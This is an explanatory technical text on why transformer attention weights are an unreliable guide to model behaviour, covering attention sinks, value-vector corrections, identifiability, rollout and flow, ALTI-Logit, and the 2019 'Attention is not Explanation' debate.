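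Barbero and colleagues argued that heads that do nothing are useful because they limit how much information attention layers mix between positions. Too much mixing over many layers makes the vectors at different positions increasingly alike, and a head that attends to the sink mixes almost nothing. The researchers derived a bound on how much a change at one token can affect the vector at another, and concluded that larger models and longer training texts should produce more sinks.

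Their measurements fit the theory. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that put more than 0.8 of their attention on the start marker was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. But the models differ in many ways besides depth, so this trend doesn't really test the theory. The researchers also trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many.

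In one experiment on Gemma 7B, the effect of changing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", spread much further to other positions when the start marker was removed. But removing the marker can damage a model in other ways. In small models that had always seen it first in training, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Such damage may partly explain the Gemma result.

Sun and colleagues dispute the link with long texts. Their 7-billion-parameter model had sinks in 42% of heads when trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, and in 46% when the limit was 4,096. When they trained only on predictions late in a text, from position 1,024 to 5,120, the share of heads with a sink fell to 8%, and perplexity on ordinary text stayed at 10.1. If sinks mainly protected against over-mixing in long texts, this training should have produced more of them. Sun and colleagues think sinks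 let some heads concentrate on nearby words by taking up weight that would otherwise go to distant ones.

The small models at 128 tokens may be compatible with these results, since Sun and colleagues tested nothing that short. Sinks collapse under training on late positions, which is harder to reconcile with Barbero and colleagues' claim that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes a narrower claim, that sinks are necessary for tasks in which a model must respond to a trigger and otherwise do nothing, much like the apostrophe head. In all of these accounts, attention to the sink reduces what a head takes in from the rest of the text.

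This may not hold for every kind of model. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that take both images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink carries global information that affects the output. So it is worth checking the length of the value vector before dismissing attention to the first token.

### Gates and learned sinks

If heads use the sink to switch themselves off, a model with a better way to do this should not need a sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, although their main aim was to improve performance. They added a gate to each head that multiplies the head's averaged values by numbers between 0 and 1. The gate computes these numbers from the vector at the query position, so a head can be active at one word and inactive at the next.

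In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the typical largest activation from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76. The first token still received 30% of attention when all heads shared the same gate values, and 36% when the gate values did not depend on the text. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in their model. A gate for each head reduced the share of heads with a sink from 46% to 6%, while a fixed gate left it at 41%. These results are the best evidence that sinks substitute for a gate, because the sinks nearly disappear only when each head can switch off separately in response to the text.

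In a gated model, the first token no longer fills the list of top pairs, so the list looks more sensible. But large weights on ordinary words may come from heads whose gates are almost closed, since the average gate value in Qiu and colleagues' model was 0.116. Without the gate values, these pairs are harder to recognise as irrelevant than pairs with the first token.

Another solution is to change the softmax so that the weights on the text need not sum to 1. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models do this with a learned number $b$ for each head, which adds a term to the denominator:

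$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

With the scores of 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example and $b = 4$, the weights are 0.112, 0.041 and 0.015, which sum to 0.169. The other 0.831 goes to the learned sink. According to *Heads of Security* (2026), the model discards this share without rescaling the rest. The effect is the same as attending to an extra token with a value vector of zero. In these models, subtracting the sum of a head's visible weights from 1 shows how inactive the head is, unless the script has already rescaled the weights.

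The extra term in the softmax denominator probably has to be learned to work well. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 proposal to add a constant 1 to the denominator. When Xiao and colleagues trained a small model this way, it still relied on its first tokens. Its perplexity was 19.9 when it kept only the first token and the recent text in memory, and 18.0 when it kept the first four tokens instead of one. A model trained with a learnable sink token at the start of every text reached 18.0 with only that token and the recent text in memory.

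### A statistic that a sink distorted

Sinks can also distort averages that aren't meant to measure attention to the first token. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) measured how attention declines with distance. They averaged the weight on the token a given distance back over all heads and layers, using 30 sampled query positions in each text of up to 512 tokens. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this average fell from 0.0110 at a distance of 5 tokens to 0.0014 at 95, then jumped to about 0.040 at exactly 100, 3.7 times the level at distance 5. In OPT-1.3B, it jumped to 2.6 times the level at distance 5. In GPT-2, it also jumped, but only to 15% below the level at distance 5.

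Words 100 tokens apart have no special connection in language. Dangal and Shakya attribute the jump to their sampling, which at this distance could land on the first token. If the first token received a weight of 0.6 and other distant tokens received 0.0014, the average would reach 0.040 with the first token in only 6.5% of the samples.

The researchers left this distance out of their analysis, which removes the jump but not the sink's effect on the other distances. At 80 tokens, the averages in all three models were between 0.0011 and 0.0021, compared with 0.0125 per token if the weight were split evenly over 80 tokens. Weight that goes to the first token can't go to the others, so part of the apparent forgetting over distance may come from inactive heads.

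### Removing the sink from a list

The usual remedy is to drop the first position from the list and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. This misses sinks elsewhere in the text. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) reports sinks at later tokens, especially in the middle layers, and flags any token that receives more than a chosen multiple of the average attention. In the translation model NLLB-200, sinks depend on the token rather than its position. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found them on the language tag and on punctuation, so its analysis keeps only the content words. Filtering by received attention can also remove a word that many heads attend to for good reason, and a long value vector is a sign of this error.

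Ranking pairs by output size also moves most sinks down the list, because their value vectors are short.

The first token should stay in the prompt whichever remedy one uses. If a script omits the start marker for a model that always had it in training, the first token may drop out of the list, which looks like an improvement. But in Barbero and colleagues' small models, removing the marker cut the share of heads with a sink from 91% to almost zero and left the models barely able to predict text.

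Removing sinks also hides which heads were inactive. Suppose a prompt repeats a name, and a developer wants to know why the model failed to continue the repetition. An induction head with 0.97 of its weight on the first token did not find the earlier occurrence, or did not match it strongly enough. Masking the first token and rescaling the other weights would obscure this by inflating the small remaining weights. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) raised a similar objection to BERT studies that excluded special tokens, because attention between words alone may give a false picture if attention to the special tokens matters.

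A simple solution is to leave the sink out of the ranking and print its weight in a separate column beside each pair. The developer can then compare sink weights between the failing prompt and one that works. If an induction head's sink weight is 0.97 on the failing prompt and 0.20 on the working one, that head is worth ablating, even though the first token itself does not explain the answer.

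## What the equations leave undetermined

The equations of an attention head allow a word with a large weight to have almost any effect on the answer, even after a developer has excluded the attention sinks. Some of the information needed to determine that effect is available from other quantities in the same forward pass, but some requires running the model again.

### Size and sign

A head writes the sum of its weights times the transformed values. To see what this does to one possible next token $w$, take $u_w$, the part of the final matrix that produces the logit of $w$. The head's direct effect on that logit, setting layer normalisation aside again, is

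$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \left( u_w \cdot W_O W_V \, x_j \right)$$

The bracket is the effect per unit of weight. It depends on the OV circuit, so nothing in a printout of weights limits its size or its sign. The earlier example had weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose the effects per unit of weight are 0.1, 2.0 and -1.0:

| Key | Weight | Effect per unit of weight | Contribution to the logit |
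|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Second | 0.245 | 2.0 | 0.49 |
| Third | 0.090 | -1.0 | -0.09 |

The pair at the top of the list contributes least. The third pair makes the token less likely, but its attention weight cannot show this because softmax outputs are never negative. Researchers have found heads in real language models that lower the logit of the token they attend to.

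In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring each pair by the length of the vector it adds, the same quantity used in the ranking by output size. They applied this measure to BERT's 144 heads on 992 Wikipedia passages. Before weighting, the transformed vectors in an average head varied in length by about 22% around their mean. In the head with the most variation, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so two pairs with equal weights could add vectors whose lengths differed thirteenfold.

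The correction mattered most for special tokens and punctuation, which had very large weights but contributed little. For separators, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of -0.69, so the heads that attended to separators most tended to have the shortest vectors for them. This supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion that attention to a separator does nothing. For ordinary words the correlation was only -0.06. The correction can still change how two ordinary words rank against each other, but it doesn't raise or lower ordinary words as a group.

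BERT also seems to reduce the contribution of common words through their values. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weights had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06). A list sorted by weight therefore tends to overstate how much common words contributed.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the correction on a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, they took the German word with either the largest weight or the longest weighted vector, and compared the result with human alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using lengths, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, a standard alignment program. Human alignments reflect which matches look right to people, so the lower error rate is better evidence that the lengths are plausible than that they are faithful to the model's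 computation.

A vector's length has no sign either, and two long vectors can cancel if they point in opposite directions. Computing the contribution in the last column of the table avoids both problems. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, do this for every layer and add up the results for each position. They often apply it to the difference between two logits, such as those of "has" and "have", to explain why the model scored one word above the other. The sum covers only what attention adds directly to the logits. If a feed-forward part transforms a head's output, the method attributes the result to the feed-forward part and does not trace it back any further.

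### Different weights, the same output

Different attention weights can produce the same output. For example, if a head's values are single numbers and a text has three tokens with values 1, 0 and 0.5, the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give an output of 0.5. The first set shows attention only to the first two tokens, and the second only to the third. Later layers receive the same number in both cases, so the difference in weights cannot affect what they compute.

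Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this happens in general when a text has more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions. Suppose we change each weight $a_j$ in a row by some amount $\delta_j$. The output stays the same if

$$\sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

The first condition keeps the average of the values unchanged, which gives 64 equations when the values have 64 dimensions. The second keeps the sum of the weights at 1, which adds one more equation. A row over 512 tokens has 512 unknown changes, so at least 512 - 64 - 1 = 447 of them remain free, and more if some of the equations are redundant. In the example with three tokens and one value dimension, the same count leaves one free dimension, and the solutions are all the weights of the form $(t, t, 1-2t)$ with $t$ between 0 and 0.5.

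The weights must also stay non-negative. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough change in any of the free directions is allowed, though it may have to be very small if many of the weights are close to zero. If a head puts all its weight on one token, an alternative exists only if some mixture of the other tokens' values exactly reproduces that token's value, as 1 and 0 do for 0.5 in the example. The theorem therefore matters less for the near-certain weights at the top of a printed list than for rows where the attention is spread out. In a model with a causal mask and 64-dimensional value vectors, it also does not apply to the first 65 rows unless some of the values are redundant.

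Brunner and colleagues suggested removing the part of the weights that cannot affect the output. They call the remainder effective attention, and it is the same for every set of weights that gives the same output. In the example, both (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) reduce to (0.4, 0, 0.2), which still gives 0.5. The second token gets no weight because its value is zero. The new weights no longer sum to 1, and on other inputs some can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that also gives a unique result but keeps the weights a probability distribution.

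In BERT, effective attention removed the peaks on separators in the middle layers and on punctuation in the last layers, much as the correction for vector length did. With fewer than 64 tokens, however, effective attention is identical to the raw weights, while the correction for vector length changes the result at any text length. Kobayashi and colleagues add that effective attention reflects only whether part of the weights cancels, not how long the vectors are.

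One objection is that a trained model computes only one of these patterns on this text, and the others play no part. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) make a related criticism of the proof in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*. They argue that it covers only how a head uses its weights, not how the head produces them. A head with key vectors of $d_k$ entries can only produce tables of scores with rank at most $d_k$, so it may be unable to produce many of the alternative weights with any query and key matrices. They conclude that weights are unique more often than the original proof suggested, especially when key vectors are small, but can still be non-unique.

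The objection settles where a head attended, but it does not justify using the weights to explain the output. If a quite different row of attention weights would have given the same result, the output did not depend on which of the two rows the head used. The proof shows only that such rows exist, but researchers who searched for them in text classifiers found many that left the prediction almost unchanged.

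### When a position no longer stands for its token

After the first layer, a head compares vectors that already contain information from other positions, like the "a" in the Zambia text. Brunner and colleagues estimated how much of each vector in BERT still came from its own token, using gradients to measure how sensitive the vector was to each input token. The typical share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token contributed the most at 30% of positions.

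Even so, a simple linear map recovered the original token from the last layer's vector 93% of the time when the candidates were limited to tokens in the same text. So the token names in a printout are usually still correct labels for the positions, but they are a poor guide to what information a head took from them.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. Both start by averaging the weights over all heads in a layer. Each position also keeps its own vector through the residual stream, and the methods assume that this accounts for half of the result:

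$$A = 0.5 \, W + 0.5 \, I$$

Attention rollout replaces each layer's table of averaged attention weights, $W$, with $0.5W + 0.5I$, where the identity matrix $I$ stands for each position keeping what it had. It then multiplies these tables together, from the first layer to the last. Suppose the second position puts 0.8 of its weight on the first position and 0.2 on itself in the first layer, then 0.1 and 0.9 in the second. Its adjusted rows are (0.4, 0.6) and (0.05, 0.95). With a causal mask, the first position can attend only to itself, so rollout gives the first token a share of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.43 at the second position, although its weight in the second layer was only 0.1.

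Attention flow treats the same numbers as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from a position in the last layer back to each input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the first token gets 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45 and the second gets 0.6. These amounts need not sum to 1. Flow is also much slower, because its running time grows with the fourth power of the text length. *AtMan* (2023), which presents a different explanation method based on changing attention scores, rules out flow for large language models for this reason.

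Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small transformer with six layers and no causal mask. It had learned to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, for example after "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token, measured how much the model's confidence changed, and compared the ranking of words with the ranking from attention. The average rank correlations were:

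| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | -0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow are clearly better than raw weights in the last layer. But raw weights from the first layer, where each position still represents its own token, do about as well as either method at its best. The gain also nearly disappeared on a second model, a small version of BERT trained to classify film reviews. On that model, Abnar and Zuidema found last-layer correlations with gradients of 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

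Both methods assume that information moves in proportion to the attention weights. They ignore the feed-forward layers and the length and direction of the value vectors, so they don't show the size or sign of a token's contribution. They also give the same result for every candidate output, so they cannot explain why a model chose "has" over "have".

Abnar and Zuidema warn that, without a correction, a causal mask will bias both methods towards the first tokens. Attention sinks make this worse. In Qiu and colleagues' model without a gate, the first token received an average of 46.7% of the attention. If it received that share in every layer, rollout would assign it about 93% of the credit after ten layers. In a question-answering test that AtMan's developers ran on a generative model, rollout's average precision at finding the relevant words was 23.1, against 73.7 for AtMan. Researchers still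 use rollout, though with more caution. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as an approximate description of how attention spreads information, not of what happens to the model's vectors.

In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) measured how well BERT's attention weights reflect the influence of the original tokens. They used the same kind of gradient measure on 1,800 texts, each limited to 64 tokens so that the weights would be unique. A head's weights correlated above 0.85 with the influence of the vectors entering that head in 90% of heads. Their correlation with the influence of the original tokens was below 0.5 for most heads after only four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers.

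Treating attention to a position as attention to the original word there can lead to wrong conclusions about what a head does. In the later layers of BERT, the influence of the original words is spread fairly evenly before and after the query, even though most heads attend mainly to positions after it. This is possible because those positions already contain information from earlier words.

Pascual and colleagues also found that heads attending to separators were drawing on context from the whole text, which the separators had stored. This is still compatible with the view that attention to a separator does nothing, because the gradient measure rescales all influences to sum to 1. It shows where a head's output came from, even if that output was very small.

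The best way to handle both mixing and the problem of sign is to combine the two corrections, as Ferrando and colleagues do in ALTI-Logit. In their example, a model is about to predict "time", and the vectors at two earlier positions add 10 and 4 to the logit for "time". If half of the first vector and a quarter of the second came from the word "upon", the method credits "upon" with 10 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 6.

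In tests on GPT-2 and other models, using sentences where grammar determines which earlier word matters, ALTI-Logit identified that word better overall than gradients or deleting words did. For example, after "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small preferred "has" to "have" by 3.1 logits, and ALTI-Logit correctly identified "report" as the word that mattered. Leaving out the step that traces how information from different words mixes gave similar results overall, but did worse when the decisive word was far from the prediction.

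A match with grammar again tests plausibility, since a model could get the verb right for some other reason. GPT-2 XL was much more likely to choose the wrong word when the decisive words contributed little, which is more informative. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) have since extended ALTI-Logit to the Llama models in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They left out rollout because earlier comparisons had found rollout inferior to methods that break down the logit.

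### Competition between keys

As the first worked example showed, a word's weight can drop because another word matched better, with no change in its own score. The ratio of two weights is safer to interpret, because it depends only on the two scores:

$$\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{ik}} = e^{\,s_{ij} - s_{ik}}$$

In that example, raising the third score cut the first weight from 0.665 to 0.245, but its ratio to the second weight stayed at 2.72. A developer comparing two prompts can use these ratios to tell why a word's weight fell. If its ratios to the weights of the other original words stayed the same, a new competing word caused the drop. If those ratios changed too, the query-key scores of the original words changed relative to each other.

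Attention weights and their ratios depend only on differences between scores, so neither shows how well a key matched the query in absolute terms. A weight of 0.665 may belong to a strong match or to the best of three poor ones.

Because keys compete for attention, a key's contribution to the logit can also differ from the effect of removing it. In the table, the first key contributes 0.07 to the head's total of 0.47. If we mask this key so that the head can't attend to it, its weight goes to the other two keys, which now have weights of 0.731 and 0.269, and the total rises to 0.731 × 2.0 - 0.269 × 1.0 = 1.19. The first key's presence therefore lowered the logit by 0.73, despite its small positive contribution, because it took weight away from the second key. When debugging, one usually wants to know the effect of removing a key rather than its contribution.

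ALTI-Logit and many similar methods treat the attention weights as constants, so they can measure only a key's contribution with those weights held fixed. Arras and colleagues describe an alternative, AttnLRP, which also assigns credit to the weights. Wherever the model multiplies a weight by a value, AttnLRP gives half of the credit to each, then passes the weight's half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. The result therefore reflects competition between keys, though the equal split is a convention and other splits would give different results. Masking a key and running the model again avoids having to choose a split.

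### Many attention patterns for one task

All of this concerns a single trained model. More generally, a model can master a task without attending in a way that reflects the task, so its attention patterns may not reveal its method. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed this even for a very simple task.

The task is to continue strings of brackets nested up to a fixed depth. Every opening bracket needs a closing bracket of the same type, in the right order, so "([])" is valid and "([)]" is not. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to identify the type of the most recent unmatched opening bracket. A programmer would use a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its partner arrives. One would expect an attention head to attend to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had reported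 patterns like this.

Wen and colleagues studied transformers with two layers, in which the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. They proved that, under some technical conditions, such a model can predict perfectly at every length only if matched pairs cancel out in the second layer. For an opening bracket and its partner, with scores $s$ and transformed values $v$, this means

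$$e^{s_{\text{open}}} \, v_{\text{open}} + e^{s_{\text{close}}} \, v_{\text{close}} = 0$$

Any number of matched bracket pairs can be inserted into a string without changing the correct answer. If each pair added even a small vector to the sum, enough pairs would outweigh everything else, and the model could no longer tell which bracket was still open. There is also a proof of the converse, that a model in which matched pairs add zero to the sum can solve the task if its final feed-forward part is large enough.

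The condition barely constrains the attention pattern. The gap between the scores of an opening bracket and its partner must be the same for every closing bracket that attends to them, but it can be any size because the values can compensate for it. Even uniform attention, which gives every earlier position the same weight, works. If the value of each closing bracket is the opposite of its partner's, the average contains only the unmatched brackets, and the feed-forward part can identify the last one. In "([]", the square brackets cancel and the round one remains. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention to be uniform and trained the rest of the model, it reached over 99% accuracy. A second theorem shows that matched pairs must nearly cancel in models that are nearly perfect.

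Training might still favour the stack-like pattern, so the researchers trained small models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All of them chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most did not show the stack-like pattern. To measure how much the patterns varied, they trained 40 copies from different random starting points and added up the squared differences between their attention weights on one string of 16 brackets. The average difference between two copies was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. Two models that do the same task equally well can therefore have attention patterns almost as different as random ones.

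When the first layer passed on only type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24. The patterns still changed with the learning rate and with how the first layer encoded the brackets, but a more constrained design clearly narrows the range of solutions that training finds. The ordinary models were also far from perfectly accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and their accuracy improved with an added training goal that encouraged matched pairs to cancel. Some of the variation may therefore come from models learning different imperfect shortcuts.

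A clear attention pattern can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained other models to copy a string of brackets. One single-layer model reached over 90% accuracy, even though its head appeared to attend only to closing brackets, which does not help with copying. The model could do the task without attention because the residual stream already carries each token to its own output position.

The theorem applies to larger models in one sense, since a model with more layers and heads has at least as many ways to solve the task. It doesn't determine which of these a model will learn from natural language. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often find heads with recognisable patterns in language models, and their result is compatible with that and with studying whole circuits. The model with uniform attention is easy to understand from its values, which add opening brackets and subtract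 closing ones, but not from its attention weights alone, which are all equal.

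## Tests on text classifiers: does changing the weights change the prediction?

In 2019, researchers began to replace the attention weights in trained text classifiers to see whether the predictions changed. A dispute followed, and people still cite it when they argue over whether attention explains a model. Most of the dispute concerned recurrent networks with a single attention layer, an older design than the transformer, so the results don't apply directly to language models with hundreds of attention heads.

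A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries a running state from each word to the next. The classifiers in the dispute mostly used a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, so the vector $h_i$ at each word can contain information from the whole text. An attention layer then gives each word one weight:

$$u_i = \tanh(W h_i + b), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{u_i \cdot c}}{\sum_m e^{u_m \cdot c}}$$

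The model learns $W$, $b$ and $c$ in training and uses the same values for every text. A final layer turns the weighted average of the vectors into a prediction. These models have one set of attention weights per text, and no residual stream carries information around the attention layer, so they look like the best possible case for reading the weights as an explanation.

### Comparing and replacing the weights

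Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested such models on film reviews, news articles, hospital records and other texts. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, words with large weights should also rank high on other measures of importance. They used two such measures, the gradient, computed with the weights held fixed, and leave-one-out ablation, which deletes one word at a time.

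To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of words and checks whether both rankings put the two words in the same order. If the rankings agree on $C$ pairs and disagree on $D$, then, ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings and -1 for reversed rankings. A tau of 0.4 means the two rankings order 70% of pairs the same way.

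With the recurrent encoder, the mean tau between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. Between weights and leave-one-out scores, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Jain and Wallace also tried an averaging encoder, which processes each word separately before the attention layer averages the results, and the mean tau with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect that the recurrent encoder lowers the correlation because each attention weight applies to a vector that may describe the whole text, whereas gradients and leave-one-out scores apply to the word itself.

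In their next tests, they kept the vectors fixed, shuffled the weights of each text 100 times, and took the median change in the output. In the negative review where "waste" stood out, the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive, and shuffling moved this by a median of 0.006. This change is small partly because the probability was already close to zero. Going from 0.010 to 0.016 takes a change of almost half a unit in the logit, which would move a probability of 0.5 to about 0.62.

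Shuffling also had little effect on many other texts, including some where one word had a very large weight. The main exception was a model that detected diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. When it predicted diabetes, shuffling often changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace think that a few words in those summaries were decisive, so it mattered whether the model attended to them.

They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but leave the output almost unchanged. For classification, they allowed the output to change by at most 0.01. They measured how much two sets of weights differed with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that give weight to entirely different words. The search treated the weights as free numbers and adjusted them separately for each text.

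For many texts, the search found weights almost as far from the original ones as possible. In the film review, the new weights highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the output was still 0.01. Large original weights made such alternatives only slightly harder to find. Texts with a diabetes prediction were again different, with alternatives closer to the original weights. Jain and Wallace concluded that people should not use attention weights to pick out the words responsible for a prediction, at least in recurrent models.

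### Removing weights until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith independently studied the same problem in *Is Attention Interpretable?* and set a lower standard. They tested only whether the weights ranked the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, even if those vectors no longer stood for particular words. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and reran the final layer. Without rescaling, the average vector would have shrunk in a way that never occurred in training.

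The models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible labels. Removing the largest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but in most cases it did not change the predicted label. Even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, removing either often had nearly the same effect.

Serrano and Smith then removed weights from largest to smallest and counted how many removals it took to change the decision. A good ranking should put the vectors that support the decision near the top, so few removals should be enough. They compared this order with a random one and with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight.

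The attention order often beat the random order but did worse than the gradient order. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was. In ten of these models, the gradient order was faster on more than half of all texts.

Attention did better at picking a single item. In 14 of the 24 models, removing the item with the largest weight flipped the decision more often than removing the item with the largest gradient. The gradient order must therefore have gained its advantage on texts where several items had to be removed to flip the decision. The top item is the more dependable part of the attention ranking, although removing it alone rarely flipped the decision.

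In models that attended over hundreds of words, the decision often flipped only after a large share of them had been removed. One reason is that a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which may be enough to classify it. Decisions also flipped much sooner with an encoder that mixed each word only with its two neighbours on either side, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention generally ranked the vectors at least as well as gradients did. Jain and Wallace found the same pattern with their averaging encoder.

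### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, repeated Jain and Wallace's experiments with recurrent models on six of the original datasets. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the conclusions drawn from shuffled and adversarial weights, and they proposed four tests of their own.

The first test checks whether a model needs attention at all. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained each classifier with uniform weights, so that every word counted equally, and compared F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for a perfect classifier. On AG News, a news dataset, the score was 0.960 with uniform weights and 0.964 with learned ones. On Diabetes, the scores were 0.706 and 0.775 respectively. They dropped AG News and another news dataset because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Shuffling the weights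 will change little in a model that hardly needs them, but that doesn't show whether the same is true of models that do. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) proposes a similar check for pretrained transformers, replacing the attention weights with constant ones.

The second test measures how much the weights vary by chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random starting points. The weights were similar across models on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, but differed widely on summaries without a diabetes diagnosis, so very different adversarial weights are less surprising there. This variation is also a problem for using the weights as an explanation, because if two training runs give similar predictions with different weights, a heat map from one run partly reflects its random starting point.

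The third test used the recurrent model's learned weights in a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help a model that has no access to context. On Diabetes, this word-level model scored 0.404 with uniform weights, 0.699 when it learned its own weights and 0.753 with the recurrent model's weights. The recurrent model's weights are therefore far from arbitrary. However, weights can be useful to one model without describing how another model reached its decision. The recurrent model also processed the whole text before computing its weights, so they may have passed on some of the context that the simpler model lacked.

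The fourth test answers the objection that Jain and Wallace had changed weights by hand, one text at a time. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second full classifier to match the first one's outputs while attending differently. For each text, its training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures the difference between the two models' predictions, $\hat{y}_a$ and $\hat{y}_b$, and the second measures the difference between their weights. A larger $\lambda$ rewards different weights more strongly. The researchers also gave the adversarial weights to the word-level model. The table shows the F1 scores on the four datasets they kept, with $\lambda = 0.001$ for the adversarial models:

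| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Recurrent, trained to attend differently | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Word-level, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-level, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
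| Word-level, weights from the first recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-level, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On IMDb film reviews, the adversarial classifier was as accurate as the original. On average, their attention weights diverged by 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, while their predictions differed by only 0.022. On the Diabetes dataset, the adversarial classifier lost much of its accuracy when its weights diverged by a similar amount. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that adversarial weights exist, but that Jain and Wallace's search had made it look considerably easier than it is to change the weights without changing the predictions.

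The word-level model mostly performed poorly with the adversarial weights. On IMDb and SST, it did much worse with them than with uniform weights. Anemia was the exception, with a score of 0.932. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this partly to the dataset's large share of positive examples and partly to a few highly predictive words that an adversary could not easily avoid. The adversarial weights were also closer to the original weights on Anemia than on the other datasets.

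These results show that the adversarial weights on IMDb did not pick out words that were informative on their own. Yet the classifier that used those weights was accurate, even though its final layer received only the weighted average. The encoder had probably moved useful information into the positions with high weights. If so, the weights correctly show which vectors the model used, but reading them as a list of important words would be a mistake. Other researchers later trained models in which the attention weights obscure the information used in much the same way.

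An experiment in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) fits this account. It grouped vectors by the rank of their attention weight and estimated how much information each group carried about the model's output. With a bidirectional LSTM and the form of attention described above, groups with larger weights tended to be more informative, even after adversarial training. Results were less consistent with scaled dot-product attention, the kind used in transformers. Because the estimates combine many texts, they can't show that the top vector on any one text was the most informative.

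### Must an explanation be unique?

Jain and Wallace assumed that if very different weights would have given the same prediction, the original weights can't show why the model made it. In their example, "waste" and "was" cannot both have been responsible for the negative rating. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides an explanation, not necessarily the only one. A typical IMDb review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so the equations of attention imply that many different sets of weights will give nearly the same result.

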